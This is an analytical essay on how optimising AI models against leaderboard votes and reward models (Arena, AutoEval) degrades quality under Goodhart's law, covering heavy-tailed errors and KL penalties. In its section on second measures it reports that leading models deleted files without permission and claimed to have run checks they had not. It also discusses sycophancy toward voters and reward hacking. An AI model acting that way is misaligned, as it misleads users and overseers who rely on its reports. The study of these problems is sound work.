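If a habit of style is easier to pass on than a skill, bias will grow faster than quality. For example, if nine-tenths of each round's gain in bias carried over to the next pool, but only half of the gain in quality did, ten rounds would yield about 104 points of bias and 58 of quality.

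Bias also grows faster than quality if the variants become more alike in quality. If the spread of quality falls by half to 5 points while the other two stay at 10, the winner of a round gains 3.3 points of quality and 13.3 of bias. The gains are proportional to the variances, so with half the spread of bias, quality gains a quarter as much. This may be a realistic worry for mature models, whose variants can still differ a lot in manner when they are hard to tell apart in ability.

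Bias could also stop increasing, because an answer can use only so many emojis and voters may tire of a habit they once liked. A gain of 115 points is 11.5 standard deviations of the original pool, so by then the model is far outside the range in which anyone observed how style relates to quality. The regressional effect may have become an extremal one, with each further point of bias reducing quality.

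Bradley-Terry scores are relative, so if every company gains 231 lasting points this way, the ranking doesn't change. Users still get the better quality, along with any harm from the extra style.

An experiment with web pages gives some idea of how a measure becomes less reliable over repeated rounds of optimization. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) had one language model rank pages for 20 queries in each of six fields, such as retail and news. A simple statistical model then identified the features that top-ranked pages shared, and another language model rewrote some of the losing pages to have more of those features. After 20 rounds, the correlation between a page's closeness to the winning features and its quality, as judged by a third language model, had fallen in all six fields, by 0.07 on average.

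The pages hardly got worse in several fields, and in retail they got better. When the rewriting targeted random features instead, the correlation fell much less or not at all, which suggests that optimizing for the ranking caused most of the drop. This was an intervention on documents, so it doesn't confirm the arithmetic above, but it illustrates that a proxy can lose information about the goal while performance on the goal stays roughly the same.

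### When the error has a heavy tail

The ten-round example used normally distributed errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such values are much more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution largely determines whether further optimisation is harmless, useless or harmful.

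Comparing a good variant with a real value of 1 to a poor one with a real value of 0 shows why. Each variant's score is its real value plus an error, so the good variant can reach any given score with an error one unit smaller than the poor one's. The table shows how many times more likely the good variant is than the poor one to reach each score. The normal and exponential errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With the power-law error, the chance of exceeding *x* is *x* to the power −2.5, for any *x* above 1.

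| Score to reach | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, a very high score is overwhelming evidence that the variant is good. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger once the score is high enough. With power-law errors, the evidence gets weaker at very high scores, because even a good variant needs an enormous error to reach them, and needing one unit less than a bad variant makes hardly any difference.

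El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and measured with an added, exponentially distributed error. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal among the selected candidates rises at first and then stays level. If the error averages 0.25, for example, the expected goal levels off at 0.77 once only the top quarter of candidates are kept.

When the error follows a power law, the goal rises as selection intensifies, peaks, and then falls back to the average of the unselected pool, so regressional Goodhart isn't always as benign as Garrabrant suggested. A developer who shrinks every lead by the same fraction, which is correct under the normal model, will badly overrate a top scorer whose lead is nearly all error.

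However, as long as the error is independent of the goal, selection can't leave users worse off on average than a random draw, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score.

The goal may also have a heavy tail, meaning that a few variants are exceptionally good. If exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, a high score remains an excellent sign. If the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually does harm, but the harm may appear only under very strong pressure. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the chooser has to keep only the best one in about four million candidates, or 15 nats of pressure, before the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates turns negative.

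They also offer a much more pessimistic rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive. By this rule, a developer who picks one variant of 27 would need a correlation of about 0.9993. The difference between the two examples shows that a correlation alone is a poor guide to how much selection is safe.

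### Errors that depend on the goal

Selection can do unlimited harm when the error in the score depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest for the worst candidates. The highest scores then come from candidates that are very bad and greatly overrated, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. In the earlier three-answer example, the flattering answer similarly had the lowest quality and the largest error.

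A follow-up paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drops the assumption of independence and defines the outcomes by what happens to the goal:

- *Benign*: the correlation between proxy and goal fades, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

The 2024 paper used "strong" differently, to mean a negative correlation among the top candidates. When the goal is bounded and the error is independent and follows a power law, the effect is strong by that definition and only weak by the newer one, because the goal falls back to its average but not below it.

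For a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold *m* is approximately

$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and further selection keeps helping, even though the correlation fades to zero. But the fraction can be negative if the error varies more and is largest for bad candidates. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less value. A developer could detect this early, because the proxy would also be negatively correlated with the goal in an ordinary sample. With normal variables, if higher scores predict more value in the whole pool, they also do so among the top scorers.

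The paper's example of the strong outcome combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In this example, a lighter error tail makes the expected goal fall faster. When the error's density falls off as *x* to the power −3, the expected goal shrinks roughly as 1/*m*²; with a power of −4, it shrinks roughly as 1/*m*³. So a developer can't rank proxies by safety from their tails without also knowing which candidates' scores the errors inflate.

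Developers usually try to limit over-optimisation by penalising a model for drifting from its original answers. Kwa and colleagues (2024) showed that this may not work when the reward is heavy-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* summarises the result as showing that there is always a model with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³, so that one answer in a billion is overrated by more than 1,000. A changed model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The average error rises by about 15, but the model diverges from the original by only 0.15 nats. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, about 0.87, the same rise would take about 150 nats. A penalty that allows 1 nat of divergence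 would therefore prevent this rise if errors were normal, but not in the first case.

Training won't necessarily find such a model. An answer that comes up once in a billion tries will hardly ever appear during training, so training can reinforce it only if reinforcing more common answers first makes it more likely.

### Are the errors in votes heavy-tailed?

Vote noise in an Arena score almost certainly isn't heavy-tailed. A vote can only be a win, a loss or a tie, and a score combines thousands of votes, so the error is close to normal unless a variant has very few votes.

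There is no good basis, however, for assuming that voter bias has a light or heavy tail. To find out, a researcher would need an independent measure of value for hundreds of variants, and would then examine the few that voters overrated most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* ends by calling for this kind of empirical work on real proxies.

A thumbs-up rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how large its errors can be. Even so, quality fell by half in the three-answer example, where the proxy never rose above 0.64. A reward model gives each answer a number that usually has no upper limit.

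Changes in raters' taste might be one source of large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a service that keeps adjusting its recommendations as a user asks for more or less of something, while the user's taste drifts towards what the service has already shown them. They scored 100,000 versions of the service with a measure that gave users' own taste ten times too much weight relative to this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction, but the version that scored highest on it had a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

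The simulated user is only a few lines of mathematics, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it isn't compelling evidence about practice. It is still a useful warning about A/B tests, because a week-long test in effect assumes that users don't change, and so may select a version that does badly with them once they do.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from results like these that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, and calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The paper seems right about the difficulty, since developers would have to predict that point from ordinary data, which contain few or no extreme cases. It also argues that harm is plausibly the default, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow. For leaderboard votes, that claim is a guess about the tail of the distribution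 of voter bias.

Their main concern is an irreversible loss of control over AI systems. Tuning a chat model for approval is easier to undo, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o showed. Developers who can reverse a mistake don't need to know the turning point in advance, as long as they have a measure that shows when they have passed it.

### Tens of variants and thousands of small changes

Picking the best of 10 to 50 variants applies 1.4 to 2.9 nats of selection pressure. Comparing this with training requires converting it into a change in the answers users get.

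Voting on 27 variants only determines which one answers users. The answers users get can therefore differ from those of a randomly chosen variant by at most 2.3 nats, the amount of selection in that choice. This limit applies to the answers to all prompts combined.

Training has no such limit. Suppose it shifts an even choice between two words to 57–43, a change of about 0.01 nats that no reader would notice. If a model makes 1,000 such choices in a long answer, the whole answer moves by nearly 10 nats, as far as picking the best of about 50,000 answers would move it. The answer to the next prompt moves just as far.

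Not all of that is pressure towards approval, because training also teaches a model facts and skills. Reinforcement learning also tends to need more nats than selection for the same improvement. So the comparison doesn't mean that training does four times as much harm. But training on votes can change a model more than a choice among tens of variants can, and extremal and causal effects get large when the change is that big.

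Repeated selection falls in between. Compared with picking at random in each round, ten rounds of best-of-27 apply up to 23 nats of selection pressure in total, with only 270 variants. Applying that much pressure in a single round would take more than 30 billion variants.

Small pools still carry some risk. If one variant in 50 has a trait that voters love but that harms users, a pool of 27 has a 42% chance of including at least one such variant, and that variant will probably win the vote.

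### AutoEval makes comparisons cheap

Collecting human votes is slow, which has limited the number of comparisons. Since July 2026, Arena has offered AutoEval, which replaces human votes with artificial ones based on a reward model's scores. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from live battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both answers. It converts the difference between the scores into a probability of winning, and Arena feeds these artificial votes into its usual ranking method together with human votes for the other models. Arena says this produces a ranking in under an hour instead of days.

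The reward model learned from millions of human comparisons. To test it, Arena trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to predict the scores of models released afterwards. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model of a pair over 90% of the time when the real gap exceeded 10 points, and always when it exceeded 15.

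Arena recommends AutoEval for shortlisting the most promising models "from a large pool" before a full evaluation with human votes. Building 1,000 separate models is expensive, but a developer can easily produce 1,000 combinations of system prompts, training checkpoints and settings. Picking the best of 1,000 applies 5.9 nats of selection pressure, compared with 2.3 for the best of 27.

Suppose again that quality and voter bias each have a spread of 10 points, and that AutoEval's own error has a spread of 5. Choosing the best of 1,000 variants with AutoEval adds about 22 points of quality, 22 of bias and 5 of AutoEval's error. Choosing the best of 27 variants with 3,000 human votes per variant adds about 13 points of quality, 13 of bias and 5 of noise. Users are better off with the larger pool if the extra bias is harmless, but if the bias is harmful, the larger pool also increases the harm.

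The 0.98 correlation was also measured on models that nobody had chosen by their AutoEval scores. Once developers choose that way, the winners will tend to be models that AutoEval overrates. The winners may also be closely related, with long-run scores only a few points apart, and an error of 5 points matters much more among them than across a whole leaderboard. Arena could check for this by repeating its test on models that each had the top AutoEval score in a large pool.

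With AutoEval, errors from vote noise can also accumulate over repeated rounds. Noise in human votes doesn't accumulate when each round brings new votes, but a reward model makes the same mistakes until someone retrains it. If a few lucky votes in its training data make it overrate a certain turn of phrase, each generation of variants can inherit that phrase and use it more. The vote noise then acts as a bias in the reward model, and can grow by 11.5 points a round along with the other growing effects.

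Arena guards against this by labeling AutoEval scores as such and updating them when enough human votes arrive. Those votes will expose a model that scores well only with the reward model, but not one that exploits the voters' own biases.

Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and trains on recent votes to keep up with them. This makes AutoEval better at predicting votes, but if flattery has changed what voters like, the reward model will learn that change along with every other.

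A reward model is also useful for training. In October 2026 Arena reported that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on 5 million Arena votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, had lifted it to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. This is direct evidence that, for images, training on Arena votes raises a model's Arena rank. Whether the images also serve users better depends on how much of the gain came from the explicit criteria and from tastes that voters would endorse on reflection.

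### Complaints and competition

The forces that push developers towards votes meet some resistance. Users complain, and they can leave.

Complaints work best when a change is sudden and easy to see, as it was with the GPT-4o update. If a model becomes slightly more agreeable in each of ten releases, no single release is likely to change enough to prompt complaints. Complaints can also press a company to keep behavior that is bad for users. Some users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and a company that only counts angry messages can't tell whether what people are defending is good for them.

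Competition has the same weakness, because a more accurate rival can win customers who check the facts, but not those who simply prefer the more pleasant answer. If one user in five checks, the accurate rival gets a fifth of the market, and the others have reason to become more pleasant still. So competition probably helps most in work like programming, where a wrong answer soon causes an error message, and least in personal advice, where people may never learn what a better answer would have done for them.

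Rival leaderboards can make a measure harder to train on. When Scale AI launched its own leaderboard, it promised never to sell or share data that was less than 60 days old and came from the same distribution as the live leaderboard (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). This keeps developers from training on the latest prompts and votes. It does little about voter bias, because voters' preference for long answers lasts much longer than 60 days. Scale AI found the same preference among its own users.

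### Second measures

A second measure helps most if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose quality has a spread of 10 points, and votes and a second measure have independent biases, each also with a spread of 10. With enough data to ignore noise, choosing the best of 27 candidates by votes alone gains 14 points of quality and 14 of bias. Choosing by the average of the two measures gains 16 points of quality and 8 of bias. Over ten rounds, these gains total about 163 and 82, so quality grows twice as fast as bias.

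The benefit shrinks if the two measures share a bias. For example, expert graders and ordinary voters may both favour a confident tone, and averaging their ratings won't remove that bias.

Arena has started to publish such measures. In July 2026 it introduced a leaderboard that combines preference with the factual accuracy of answers, which addresses the problem of voters who don't notice errors. On 8 October it launched the Arena Alignment Index, the alignment ranking from the previous section. According to Arena, the index compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which models carried out multi-step tasks. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks that they hadn't done.

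These faults are good candidates for a second measure because a satisfied user may not know about them. A user who reads that all tests passed will be pleased with the model, whether or not it ran any. Approval can therefore rise with the behaviour that the index counts against a model.

Arena also reports that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next. The index had no published scores when those models were developed, so developers couldn't have tuned the models to them, and the early results are probably more trustworthy than later ones will be. By late November the index had become one of Arena's standing leaderboards, and developers can benefit from advertising a good rank on it.

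Reporting signals separately can also help readers see where models differ. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines task completion, praise versus complaint, how well a model takes direction, and how reliably it runs commands. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the combined index by 107 points, but it was 8 points behind third-placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion. A buyer who mainly wants finished work can see that the two models are nearly level on task completion and that Fable's lead over Sonnet comes from the other signals.

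A developer may get more protection by using a second measure, such as an alignment score, as a veto than by averaging it with votes, because averaging lets a model make up for a bad alignment score by appealing more to voters. The veto still applies some pressure to the second measure, since some models will barely pass by luck.

A measure that plays no part in the choice, such as an expert grade given only to the winner, avoids even that problem. But if the developer picks another variant whenever the grade is too low, the grade also becomes a target of selection.
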